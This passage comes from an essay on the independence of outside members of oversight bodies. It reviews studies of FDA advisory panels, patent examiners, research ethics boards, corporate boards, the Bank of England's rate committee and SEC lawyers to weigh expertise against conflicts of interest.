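Later research has not settled how often ties matter. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether ties were linked to members' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Drug companies often pay for patients to travel to these meetings and have an obvious reason to choose patients whom the drug helped.

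### How the FDA checks its advisers now

In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could give to let members with financial conflicts take part in meetings. Waivers became less common, and they stayed uncommon after Congress removed the cap in 2012. From 2015 to 2024, the yearly number never exceeded about 4 percent of meeting participants. Members may have interests that are too small or too indirect to need a waiver, so these figures don't show that the conflict rate fell from 28 percent in the early 2000s to 4 percent.

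For its 2026 review, the GAO looked closely at committees that deal with opioid painkillers. Across 17 meetings from 2018 to 2025, the FDA issued 496 invitations to members. There were 15 recusals, some of them voluntary. The agency granted one financial waiver, to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing companies. It decided that the panel needed the member's expertise and that the shares, less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate, were unlikely to affect the member's judgement.

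The FDA must publish a financial waiver, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting. When a member has no disqualifying financial interest but has a relationship that could make her look partial, such as a close friendship with someone at the company, the agency can authorize her to take part if it needs her enough. It doesn't publish these authorizations, and officials say federal ethics rules generally prohibit publishing them. The FDA granted seven authorizations for the opioid meetings and 123 across all its committees between 2018 and 2024.

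The public also can't see how the agency decides what counts as a financial conflict. The FDA used to publish a ten-step procedure but withdrew it in 2019, planning to update it. By March 2026 it had not published a replacement, although Congress had ordered guidance on the subject in 2012. The GAO recommended a timetable for the guidance and publication of the current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed. (Whether disclosure changes how members vote is a separate question from whether the public can check the agency's work.)

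The form is especially likely to miss ties through charities. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked at the two members of each drug committee who represent patients and the general public. Few have consulting contracts or grants from drug companies, but many help to run charities that take the companies' money. At 38 percent of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of the two was active in a group with drug company funding. At 11 percent of the meetings, the sponsor of the drug under review was among the donors.

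How much such a tie matters depends on the member's role in the charity and how heavily the charity relies on the money. About half of the patient representatives with affiliations had senior roles such as director or founder, as did nearly three-quarters of the consumer representatives. The study measured how common the ties were but did not test whether they affected votes. Its counts are probably low, because the researchers assumed a group had no drug company donors if they could not identify its donors.

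The only place to report these ties on Form 3410 is a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form. Its instructions give examples suited to scientists, such as gifts of research materials, and do not mention charities. A patient representative could easily leave out her group's funding without meaning to hide it. Kanter and Mankowitz want the FDA to ask about it directly.

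### Experts labelled as representatives

Conflict reviews do not cover every adviser to a federal agency, so they can miss some advisers' ties. Agencies usually appoint experts as "special government employees", temporary staff who must give their own best judgement and disclose their interests. They appoint other advisers as "representatives", who speak openly for an outside group such as an industry or a trade union. Representatives do not go through the conflict review because they are expected to take their group's side.

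In a 2004 report, *Federal Advisory Committees*, the GAO found that some agencies were appointing experts as representatives even though they wanted the experts' independent advice. Representatives did not go through a conflict-of-interest review, so an agency could seat a scientist with shares in an affected company without asking about those shares, and readers of the committee's advice would take her for a neutral expert.

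The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the federal ethics rules, responded with clearer guidance on which advisers agencies may appoint as representatives. Genuine representatives are still exempt from the conflict rules. The FDA's regular committee members are generally special government employees, so the rules apply to them. Patient and consumer representatives also have to file disclosure forms, despite their title. Some committees have an industry representative, who cannot vote and is exempt from the conflict rules.

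In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust. The law requires them on certain committees, including those that review new drugs. Removing these representatives, whose industry ties are open, would do little about members who are outsiders in name only.

### Where utility commissioners come from and go

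American states set electricity, gas and water prices through public utility commissions, most of which have three or five members. Commissioners are public officials rather than part-time outside members, but the public also relies on them to be independent of the companies they oversee. Heern (2023), in *Who's controlling our energy future?*, listed the 818 commissioners who served across the 50 states between 2000 and 2020 and found biographies for 805.

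A quarter of the commissioners had worked in the utility or fossil fuel industries. The share was 28 percent among those appointed by governors or legislatures and 14 percent among those elected by voters. Backgrounds in utility regulation (42 percent) and elected office (33 percent) were more common. Many commissioners fell into several groups, and someone who spent a year at a utility early in her career counts the same as someone who spent decades there.

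Heern could trace the later work of 473 of 818 commissioners. About half of those 473 went to a regulated industry or one close to it, often as consultants, senior lawyers or executives. The true share may be lower, because former commissioners who retire are harder to find online than those who join a company. If none of the other 345 had gone to industry, the share among all 818 would be about 29 percent.

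These figures describe careers. Heern does not test whether former utility employees set higher prices, or whether commissioners who later joined a utility had favoured it. He says that the data on later jobs can't be used to test such ideas without further work. He cites other research in which regulators who came from industry made more decisions that benefited it.

Michael Peevey's career shows why the question is hard to answer from a CV. Peevey, a former president of the utility Southern California Edison, led California's commission for more than a decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions?*, he stepped down in 2014 amid allegations of a cosy relationship with Pacific Gas & Electric. It later emerged that he had held secret discussions with Edison about how much its shareholders should pay for the early closure of a nuclear plant.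 His past job might explain the talks with Edison, but it less easily explains the allegations about Pacific Gas & Electric.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

To test whether the prospect of a job affects decisions, researchers need many decisions by the same official, some involving a future employer and some not. US patent examiners make such decisions. They judge whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. These firms pay much better and advertise how many former examiners they employ.

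Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million patent applications to the examiners who judged them and the firms that filed them, then identified the examiners whom those firms later hired. These examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers than to other firms. An examiner who would normally approve 60 of 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 from the firm that later hires her.

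Tabakovic and Wollmann adjust for the usual grant rates of each firm and each examiner, because a firm that hires many examiners might file better applications and some examiners are more generous than others. Either could innocently explain a gap like this. Examiners also can't easily choose strong applications from a favourite firm, because the office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random.

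A patent examiner who was lenient toward a firm that later hired her may have wanted the job, or the firm may have hired her because she had been lenient for some other reason, such as liking its lawyers. To separate these explanations, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that did not hire her but might have. Examiners often care where they live and can't know in advance which firm will have a vacancy, so those who want a job have a reason to favor several firms in the same area. Examiners who later left for a law firm granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer.

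The researchers also looked at where each examiner had gone to university. Examiners often took jobs near where they had studied, and those who later left the patent office had been more generous to firms in that area. Those who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. An examiner chose her university before she judged any applications, so leniency towards local firms can't have caused her connection to the area. Old friendships there don't explain this well either, because the examiners who stayed should then have favoured their friends too. The extra leniency was also strongest in years when private employers were hiring heavily, which friendship wouldn't obviously explain.

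The leniency seems to have lowered the quality of the patents. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common though rough measure of an invention's importance. If the examiners had merely recognized good applications from firms they knew well, these patents should have been cited at least as often as others.

*Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door* (Katic, 2015) found a similar pattern at the US Department of Agriculture, which approves genetically modified crops. Companies with ties to its officials got better regulatory results, but only while the official was still in government. If companies mainly gained from the expertise of the officials they hired, the advantage should have continued after the hiring. Companies with poor regulatory records were also more likely to form such ties.

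The patent study is the strongest evidence here that a hoped-for job can change decisions, although its 2024 revision is still a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. It does not show that anyone struck a deal, because the figures would be the same if examiners merely wanted to avoid annoying possible employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against concluding that the patent office should restrict examiners' later jobs, since the prospect of a good job may attract talented examiners and make them work harder.

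The effect may not be the same size for outside members of oversight bodies. The examiners were mostly young, could expect a large rise in pay, and made many decisions with little real supervision. A tenured professor who votes in public a few times a year has less to gain from a company's job offer, and more people see her decisions. Someone early in her career, in a small field where the companies she judges are also the main employers, is in a position much closer to the examiners'.

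## Outside members who lack information, numbers or a vote

An outside member with no friends, money or job prospects in the institutions she oversees can still be a token member with no influence on the body's decisions. This can happen if insiders supply everything she reads, easily outvote her, or settle matters before they reach her.

Butcher, the retired scientist on Ochsner's ethics board, had many ties to the hospital but could read a difficult protocol unaided. A retired schoolteacher who has never dealt with the hospital would need help to understand one.

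### One trial from draft to minutes

Suppose the teacher holds the unaffiliated seat on a hospital's ethics board, and the hospital's cancer department wants to test a new drug. The researcher proposing the trial writes the study plan and the consent form. In an earlier study, the drug damaged the livers of three of 40 patients. He writes that patients generally tolerated it well, which is true, and puts the liver results in a long appendix. The teacher can question what she reads, but she doesn't know what he played down or where to look for it.

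The board's chair and staff then decide how to handle the proposal. If they put twelve studies on the agenda of a two-hour meeting, each gets ten minutes. Someone also has to choose the primary reviewer, the member who studies the proposal closely and presents it to the others. *IACUC Membership*, the policy of UConn Health's animal research committee, has the chair assign some reviewers and run the meetings, and lets the chair make exceptions to the committee's policies.

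Some proposals are never discussed at a meeting. According to *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals*, most American research institutions now let a single committee member approve an animal study. Federal policy allows any other member to demand a full review, but that member has to notice that the study needs one. Boards for human research have a similar process for low-risk studies. Even when the full board meets, it can vote without its unaffiliated member, because federal rules only require a nonscientist to be present.

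At the meeting the primary reviewer speaks first and so sets the topic of discussion. By the time the teacher speaks, two doctors may already have called the trial sound. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) is a poster on a project that recorded board meetings at large medical centres. In it, a lay member explains that people like lawyers, nurses and laypeople should be secondary reviewers, not primary ones. The project's early finding was that reviewers and chairs did the overwhelming majority of the talking.

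She asks how serious the liver damage was. The only person in the room who can answer is another cancer specialist, who works down the corridor from the researcher. He may well be right, but she can't check his answer. Better-qualified members also take a lot on trust. One reviewer told Lidz and colleagues that he relied on the board's oncologist for drug questions he couldn't answer himself. Another said that the board more or less accepted the science of studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), because "a lot of really good minds" had already looked at it.

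Afterwards the board's staff write the minutes. Federal rules require the minutes to include a count of the votes and a summary of disputed issues, but the staff decide whether the teacher's question amounted to a dispute. If they write that the board discussed the liver risk and was satisfied, members who review the trial a year later will probably treat the question as closed.

The teacher depends on insiders at every step, which is a problem even though nobody in this example lied or broke a rule. Most of the steps serve a good purpose, since a board with no agenda and no specialists would make worse decisions.

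### Company boards and the cost of information

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested whether outside directors do more good at companies they can easily learn about. They reasoned that outsiders are less likely than managers to put the managers' comfort ahead of the shareholders' interests, but know less about the business. By this reasoning, a company is worth more with outsiders in control of the board unless it is so hard for them to become well informed that their mistakes would lose the company more money than the managers' self-interest would.

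A chief executive who enjoys having a friendly board will keep insiders in control even at some companies where *C* is below *C\**. A law that forces more outsiders onto boards should therefore help those companies and hurt the ones where *C* is above *C\**.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required every listed company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors. In 2000, 36 percent of the companies in the sample did not meet this requirement. By 2005, these companies had raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the others had. The researchers used this forced increase to estimate the effect of outsiders, much as Coles and colleagues used the stock exchange rules to study co-option.

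They used the work of stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings from outside, to judge how hard each company was for outsiders to understand. A company counted as hard if few analysts followed it, if those analysts disagreed in their forecasts, or if the forecasts turned out badly wrong.

On average, adding outsiders had no clear effect on performance, but the effect varied with how hard it was to get information about the company. The figures below come from Duchin and colleagues' 2007 draft, which has the same main finding as the published article. They show the estimated effect between 2000 and 2005 of raising the share of outsiders by ten percentage points, or one seat on a board of ten.

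| Cost of information | Annual return on assets | Market value relative to assets | Total return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.9 points | +19% | +88 points |
| Medium | −0.5 points | −6% | +9 points |
| High | −3.9 points | −31% | −69 points |

The medium-cost figures for return on assets and on shares are indistinguishable from zero. All the low-cost and high-cost figures are statistically significant.

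The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Companies in the sample earned about 15 percent on their assets in 2000, so one extra outsider would have raised or cut that return by a fifth or more. When the researchers compared companies without using the new law, the gain in return on assets at low-cost companies was only about one-sixth as large. They think this simpler comparison understates the effect, because companies choose their directors partly in response to performance.

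The draft's regressions also don't allow companies that are hard to understand to follow a different trend from other companies. The period began near the peak of the boom in technology shares. If hard-to-understand companies did worse afterwards for reasons unrelated to their boards, the estimated effect of the new directors would include some of that decline.

Companies' own choices offer some support for the theory. In 1996, independent directors held 62 percent of board seats at the companies that were easiest for outsiders to understand and 55 percent at those that were hardest to understand. By 2005 the gap had shrunk to two points, probably in part because the new rules applied to both kinds of company.

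Later studies have mostly looked at the average effect. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, found that the American companies most affected by the rules neither outperformed the market nor stopped overpaying their chief executives. In Japan, a rapid increase in outside directors had no significant short-run effect on profits or productivity, according to the economist Masayuki Morikawa. Both results could mean that gains at some companies cancelled out losses at others, or that outside directors rarely matter.

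Many oversight bodies probably find it harder to get information than these boards did. Competing analysts study a large company's accounts every quarter, but nobody outside a hospital routinely publishes forecasts about its trials, and an assessor of an AI system may see only what the developer agrees to show.

### What unaffiliated members do on research boards

Much of the evidence on ethics boards comes from asking people about them. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 American research institutions by telephone. Most were chairs or administrators. Only seven were ordinary members, and he describes just one of those as nonscientific, so the study mainly shows how chairs and administrators see outside members.

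Klitzman's interviewees disagreed about what community members were for. Some boards let them lead the review of a whole study, while others asked them only to check that the consent form made sense. One chair said that his board gave extra weight to community members' opinions and would postpone a study whose consent form was unclear. The same chair was pleased that clergy on the board had praised its studies in church and helped to recruit patients. Klitzman points out that this is not the role community members are meant to have under the rules. A minister who recruits patients for the hospital is helping the institution she is supposed to oversee, even if she has never worked there.

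Most community members received little or no training. One person recalled being told to do what everyone else was doing. At the other extreme, an institution with about 220 board members had hired somebody full-time to find and train them.

Surveys suggest that many of these members feel unprepared. Sengupta and Lo, whose results Klitzman summarizes, questioned 32 unaffiliated and nonscientific members of eleven boards. They found that 88 percent had at least occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78 percent wanted more education, although nearly three-quarters already held advanced degrees. Some may have been hospital employees in nonscientific jobs, such as social workers, so the figures may not describe only outsiders. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed 28 nonscientists, of whom 89 percent replied. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents thought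 that reviewing the consent document was their main duty. A member who concentrates on that document can improve what patients learn about a trial but is unlikely to stop a bad trial.

Outside members who feel intimidated are not necessarily ignored. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) examined this more directly in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, observing and taping 17 meetings that community members attended and interviewing 15 of those members. The community members seldom served as primary reviewers and were hesitant to do so. As secondary or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same roles but paid more attention to confidentiality.

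Community members with no assigned role contributed much more than other members without one, and talked mostly about what the consent form disclosed. This suggests that they don't sit in silence, though the members they were compared with said very little. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied meetings at eight of the 25 American academic medical centres with the most NIH funding, and found that primary reviewers and chairs contributed substantially and that others contributed little. They suggest that smaller boards could do the same work equally well. A single outsider's vote would also count for more on a smaller board.

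Recordings of meetings are better evidence of who speaks than members' memories, but they are an imperfect guide to influence, because a short question that halts a trial matters more than a long presentation that changes nothing. Members may also behave better when researchers are recording them.

### Two outsiders among 23

Outside members of American animal research committees would struggle to win a vote even if they dominated the discussion. For *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (2012), Hansen, Goodman and Chandna obtained committee membership lists from the 25 institutions with the most NIH funding and had enough information to analyze 21 of them. They did not use interviews or observation.

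The average committee had 23 members, of whom about 67 percent were animal researchers, 15 percent were veterinarians, 10 percent were unaffiliated and 8 percent were nonscientists who belonged to the institution. Animal researchers held 93 percent of the chairs. Emory University's committee had one unaffiliated member out of 26, and the University of Alabama at Birmingham listed none, although federal policy requires one.

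A typical committee of 23 has 15 researchers, two outsiders and six other members who are veterinarians or nonscientists. Approving a study takes twelve votes, and the researchers can supply all of them. The two outsiders can change the result only if at least ten of the other 21 members also oppose the study. Even if all six veterinarians and nonscientists oppose it, at least four researchers must vote against a fellow researcher's study.

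Researchers may hesitate to do this because their colleagues will later vote on their own proposals. Hansen and colleagues cite a study by Plous and Herzog in which committees at 50 institutions approved 98 percent of their own institutions' proposals and rated them much more favourably than reviewers from elsewhere did. A high approval rate can have an innocent explanation, since researchers may fix weak proposals before the vote. The difference in ratings is more suspicious, though a committee may also know that a researcher is more careful than his paperwork suggests.

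Two of the three researchers, Goodman and Chandna, worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, yet the paper declares no conflicts of interest. Their employer is a reason for caution about their interpretation of the figures, but anyone can check the counts against the membership lists. The paper doesn't test whether committees with more outsiders decide differently. It mentions that Sweden reserves half the seats on such committees for laypeople and animal welfare experts, and Australia reserves a third. Comparing how those committees treat the same proposals would be more informative than counting American seats again.

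### External members at the Bank of England

The external members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee are in a much stronger position. They hold four of the nine votes, so they need only one insider's support for a majority. In August 2005, all four external members and one internal member voted to cut the interest rate from 4.75 to 4.5 percent, outvoting the Governor, Mervyn King, and the three other insiders.

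The Bank publishes each member's vote by name, so a member who disagrees doesn't rely on somebody else to mention it in the minutes. External members have full votes, but they still rely on the Bank's staff to brief the committee and prepare its economic forecasts. In 1999 they complained that they had too little research help of their own, and newspapers reported the dispute. The Bank then set up a small unit of economists to work for them, which gave them a means to check what insiders told them.

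Economists have used the published votes to see whether external members behave differently. Petra Gerlach-Kristen, in *Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC* (2009), found that they dissented more often than internal members and usually wanted lower interest rates. Her explanation is that external members were more averse to recessions.

Timothy Besley, Neil Meads and Paolo Surico reached a different conclusion in *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policymaking* (2008). They estimated how each member's votes responded to forecasts of inflation and output. Members favoured different average interest rates but responded to the forecasts in similar ways, and whether they came from inside or outside the Bank explained little. Besley was an external member at the time.

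These results conflict less than they seem to. A count of dissents includes only votes a member lost, while Besley and his colleagues used all the votes, and members agree most of the time. External members also disagree with one another. In early 2011 two of them, Andrew Sentance and Adam Posen, wanted opposite things: Sentance wanted higher interest rates, and Posen wanted the Bank to do more to stimulate the economy. Averaging their positions would make outsiders look much like insiders.

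Time in office also seems to matter. In *Delayed Doves* (2008), Stephen Hansen and Michael McMahon found that external members at first voted much like internal members, but began voting for lower rates than them after about a year. If external members had gradually absorbed the Bank's outlook, their votes should have moved closer to those of internal members rather than further away.

One possible reason is that new members defer to the staff until they can follow the arguments. Hansen and McMahon favour another explanation in *First Impressions Matter* (2016). They suggest that new members vote for higher rates than they would otherwise choose, to convince the public that they are tough on inflation, and relax once they have that reputation. Their model predicts that all members will soften with time and that those who care most about output will soften most, and the votes fit both predictions.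 If they are right, a published voting record gives members a reason to vote for the sake of their reputation, as well as the freedom to disagree.

### What could explain the difference

External members in London differ from unaffiliated members of American research boards in several ways at once.

| | Bank of England external member | Unaffiliated member of a large research board |
|---|---|---|
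| Share of votes | Four of nine | About a tenth on the animal research committees studied |
| Record of votes | Published by name | Usually totals only |
| Research help | Economists who work for external members | Rarely any |
| Expertise | Relevant knowledge or experience required by law | Often a layperson |
| Time | About three days a week, with a salary | Occasional meetings, often unpaid |

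Expertise probably matters most. A research assistant would be of limited use to a member who didn't know what to ask, and a published vote might only expose her confusion. Numbers probably come next, because four members who need one ally can bargain, while one or two among 23 can only try to persuade. But this ranking is a judgement based on a single committee that had all the advantages at once, and the voting studies can't separate their effects. Comparing votes before and after the research unit arrived might have helped, but the committee was only about two years old when the dispute began, so there are few earlier votes to use.

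Insiders on an ethics board also have more personal reasons to protect one another than Bank officials do. A Bank official who loses a vote on interest rates does not lose a grant, and no colleague will later retaliate against his research proposal. The same staff support and voting record might therefore achieve less on an ethics board.

A dissent doesn't show that the outsider was right, either. The studies measure how external members voted, not whether the economy would have done better if they had won more often. They also can't detect persuasion that happens before the vote. If the teacher's question about liver damage leads the researcher to rewrite the consent form and add monthly blood tests, the board may approve the trial unanimously, and a study that counts dissents would miss her considerable influence.

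## The argument that oversight needs people from the regulated side

The retired schoolteacher on the hospital's ethics board could not check what the cancer specialist told her about liver damage. Someone who had run cancer trials for twenty years could have checked it, but she would probably have ties to the hospital or to drug companies. The case for seating her anyway runs as follows:

1. Good oversight of a technical field takes detailed knowledge of that field.
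2. Most people with that knowledge have worked for or with the regulated side.
3. The regulated side tells more to reviewers it trusts.
4. The knowledge gained this way does more good than the members' bias does harm.

If all this is true, a body that strictly excludes people with ties will do its job worse than one that accepts some of them.

### Who has the knowledge

Oversight bodies clearly need knowledge of what they oversee. Duchin and colleagues' results suggest that outside directors can even do harm at companies that outsiders find hard to understand. But a body needs different kinds of knowledge, and only some of them come with ties. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Return of the Board Insiders* (2021), Mukherjee and Bonestroo separate expertise common to an industry or profession from expertise gained only by working at one firm for a long time. They found that firms appointed more long-serving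 executives to their boards in countries where the financial crisis of 2008–2010 hit company earnings hard. This shows that troubled firms wanted firm-specific knowledge, but Mukherjee and Bonestroo leave open whether it helped them.

An oversight body that needs someone who understands reactor steel can look for one abroad, at a competitor or in a related industry. If it needs to know why one plant's pumps keep failing, it may have to ask somebody who worked there. Some questions are ethical rather than technical. An oncologist can estimate how many trial volunteers will suffer liver damage, but her training doesn't equip her to judge how much damage it is fair to ask them to risk.

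Sometimes nearly all experts do have ties, but sometimes it only seems so because the oversight body hasn't searched hard enough. In the early 2000s, some of the FDA's drug committees had far fewer conflicted members than others. The supply of experts also depends on who funds their training and work. If companies fund most of the laboratories and jobs in a field, most experts will have company ties. A government could change this by paying for university posts or its own testing staff, but that would take years, too long for a body that has to fill a seat now. Public funding creates ties too, as the dispute over EPA grant holders showed, but those ties matter most when the body oversees the agency that provides the funding. If a body always accepts experts with ties, there is little reason to train experts without them, which could be a particular problem in a field as small as AI evaluation.

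### Why a chief executive might confide in a friendly board

The best-known argument that overseers learn more when they are trusted is a mathematical model of company boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007). In the model, the board advises the chief executive and also monitors him, which can mean overruling him. He knows things about the company that the board doesn't, and he wants to stay in control of the company's decisions.

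A chief executive must decide whether to share what he knows with the board. If he does, the board gives him better advice but also monitors him more closely, because taking over a decision is only worthwhile for directors who know enough to make a better one. A more independent board will use his information against him more readily, so he may tell it less. Shareholders who foresee this may do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

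Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a chief executive gains 3 points from good advice and loses 10 when the board overrules him. A tough board overrules him 60 percent of the time if it has his information and 20 percent if it doesn't. Sharing the information therefore raises his expected loss by (0.6 − 0.2) × 10, or 4 points. That is more than the advice is worth, so he keeps quiet. A friendlier board overrules him 30 percent of the time if informed and 10 percent if not. Sharing now raises his expected loss by only 2 points, so he talks. As a result, the friendly board overrules him more often than the tough one (30 percent against 20) and also gives better advice.

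Even in this example, the shareholders want the toughest board that the chief executive will still confide in, not the friendliest one available. If the two chances of overruling him rise and fall together, that board overrules him slightly less than 45 percent of the time once it is informed.

The argument depends on the chief executive being able to withhold the information. If a tough board could get it without his consent, it would overrule him 60 percent of the time, and nobody would need a friendly board. Many oversight bodies can get much of their information without consent. For example, a drug company that refuses to hand over its trial data won't get its drug approved. But it is much harder to compel an engineer to mention a private doubt, or to demand a document that nobody outside the company knows exists.

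The chief executive in the example also talks because he wants advice. He would tell neither board anything if the advice were worth nothing to him. The example therefore fits some oversight bodies better than others. A researcher may welcome an ethics board's help with a consent form, but a company facing a fine has little to gain from candour, even with a friendly panel.

Adams and Ferreira also use the model to compare companies that have one board with companies that have two, as many German companies do. An oversight body could similarly keep its advisers separate from the people who vote on penalties. The regulated side would then have to trust the advisers not to pass on what they hear.

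Evidence from real companies is indirect. Kim and Lu (2016) found that after new rules made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their fellow executives, partly by appointing people they already knew. This did not happen at companies where the chief executive gained social ties to independent directors instead, so one kind of tie seems to have replaced the other. Closer ties among executives went with better performance only where outsiders found it hard to get information. This suggests that trust is most useful where outsiders can see least, although the ties were among managers, not between managers and their overseers.

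### Reviewers who judge their own field

The most direct test of whether knowledge outweighs bias comes from research grants. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the scientists who review applications to the National Institutes of Health. A reviewer who is biased towards her own area should raise the chances of every applicant in it, good or bad, while one who understands the area better but isn't biased should widen the gap between good and bad applicants' chances.

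Li found that grant reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that on balance the benefit of their expertise "weakly" outweighed the harm from their bias. This gives the argument only a little support. If the two effects nearly cancel out, a somewhat larger bias or a somewhat smaller advantage in knowledge could reverse the result. The stakes also differ, since a bad grant mostly wastes money that could have funded a better one, while an oversight body that wrongly approves a reactor or a drug may get people killed.

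Bias can also do damage that would not show up in a comparison of individual decisions. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asks whether a scientist who expects reviewers to dislike her field would put as much effort into her research or her application. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Li adds that a student who sees a field as clubby might never enter it. Seating the best-connected experts now could therefore leave oversight bodies with fewer experts to choose from in the next generation.

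### Enforcement lawyers who later changed sides

A second test concerns people who hope to work for the other side. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; published in a journal in 2015) traced the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By mid-2011, 58 percent of them were still at the SEC and 31 percent had joined private law firms.

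An SEC lawyer who wants to join a law firm could go easy on defendants to please future employers, or fight hard to show her skill. Researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined law firms were generally about as tough as their colleagues, except that in cases with any damages, theirs were larger.

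SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the agency had been clearly tougher while they worked there. The researchers ranked firms by how many of the cases in the sample they had defended. One more case, roughly the difference between the middle of the range and the top quarter, was associated with 28 percent more in damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive, though the last result was only marginally significant. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than the rest, but there was less data on them.

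The specialist firms may have hired the best lawyers, but deHaan and colleagues reply that good lawyers who left for other firms should then also have looked tough. They add that it hardly matters to the public whether a lawyer won large damages through talent or ambition.

There were some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington, where the SEC's leaders work, brought fewer cases with criminal proceedings than those elsewhere. Defence firms that employed more former SEC lawyers also secured lower damages. A larger gap in the evidence is that the SEC doesn't reveal which investigations it dropped, so a lawyer could have done a favour before a case reached the sample. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current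 and former staff long before litigation. The researchers tried to address this by examining scandals so public that the SEC had little choice but to act, and found no extra leniency. Cox and Thomas (2019) still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

The SEC lawyers behaved in the opposite way to the patent examiners, who were generous to firms that might hire them. A likely reason is that a defence firm, unlike its clients, profits when companies fear the SEC, and it can see from court records which lawyers are good at frightening them. A patent firm wants its applications granted, and a company under review usually wants approval too, so the study of SEC lawyers gives little reassurance about an outside member who hopes to work for that company.

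### Boards with only one insider

Changes in American corporate boards are close to an experiment in keeping insiders out. *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board* (Faleye, 2015) found that the chief executive was the only employee on the board at 36 percent of the large and mid-size companies in its sample in 1998, and at 70 percent by 2011.

Faleye found that these companies' return on assets was 0.78 percentage points lower than that of other companies, against an average of 9.7 percent, and that their market value relative to assets was 4.2 percent lower. The gap in value was 5.6 percent where outsiders find the business hard to check and have less advice to offer, and 1.4 percent elsewhere, which is the pattern we would expect if missing information is the cause.

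In *Home Alone* (2017), Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues studied companies from 2003 to 2014 whose only inside director was the chief executive. According to Auburn University's Harbert College of Business, where two of the researchers worked, these companies were 27 percent more likely to commit financial misconduct. *Wright State business researchers contribute to study featured in Forbes* (2017) puts their chief executives' excess pay at an average of $4.7 million, or 82 percent more than factors such as company size and industry would predict. The researchers' explanation is that these boards lack other executives who could give them information the chief executive has not filtered.

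A rival explanation is that powerful chief executives arrange such boards for themselves. Faleye cites a study of 250 large companies by Joseph and colleagues, which found that companies were more likely to adopt these boards when they served the interests of a powerful chief executive. He could then present the board as independent while remaining its only source of inside information. If so, the low profits and high pay may result from his power, and adding another executive who reports to him might not help much. This explanation accounts less well for Faleye's finding that the loss was larger at companies that are hard for outsiders to check.

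Part of the loss is also unrelated to oversight. Chief executives promoted from within did worse in their first two years if they had never sat on the board, but then caught up. Licensing boards and drug panels don't train people to run companies, so this part of the loss would not apply to them.

Taken at face value, these studies are good evidence for having more than one insider on a board, but not for giving insiders the seats meant for outsiders. The additional directors were known to be executives, and they served alongside a large majority of people from outside the company. Someone could accept every figure in the studies and still want strict rules about who fills the outside seats.

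### Getting the knowledge without the vote

A body can also hear from experts without making them members. It can call them as witnesses, hire them as staff or let them attend as non-voting advisers. US federal rules already let ethics boards invite specialists who can't vote.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside to Full Board Independence* argues that inviting executives to occasional meetings does not produce the continuing exchange of information that comes with membership. A witness answers the questions that members think to ask, and the schoolteacher didn't know which questions to ask about the drug. Permanent staff or a regular non-voting adviser would largely solve that problem, because they can read everything and speak up unprompted. Outside analysts may help too. Posner (2017) reports on a law firm's blog that Zorn and colleagues found that attention from stock analysts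 and large investors softened the effects of one-insider boards on pay and performance, but not on misconduct.

An expert still has influence without a vote, and her bias is especially hard for others to detect. If a hospital accountant with no medical training says a drug is safe, the rest of the board will ask how he knows, but they will probably believe an oncologist who says the same.

Suppose a trial has a hidden flaw. An oncologist with ties to the hospital notices it 80 percent of the time but reports it in only 60 percent of those cases, so she exposes it 48 percent of the time. A layperson notices it 40 percent of the time and always reports it. The oncologist does better, as the expertise argument predicts. But an oncologist from another city who notices it 70 percent of the time and always reports it does far better than either, so the case for appointing the first oncologist depends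 heavily on whether anyone has looked for an outside expert.

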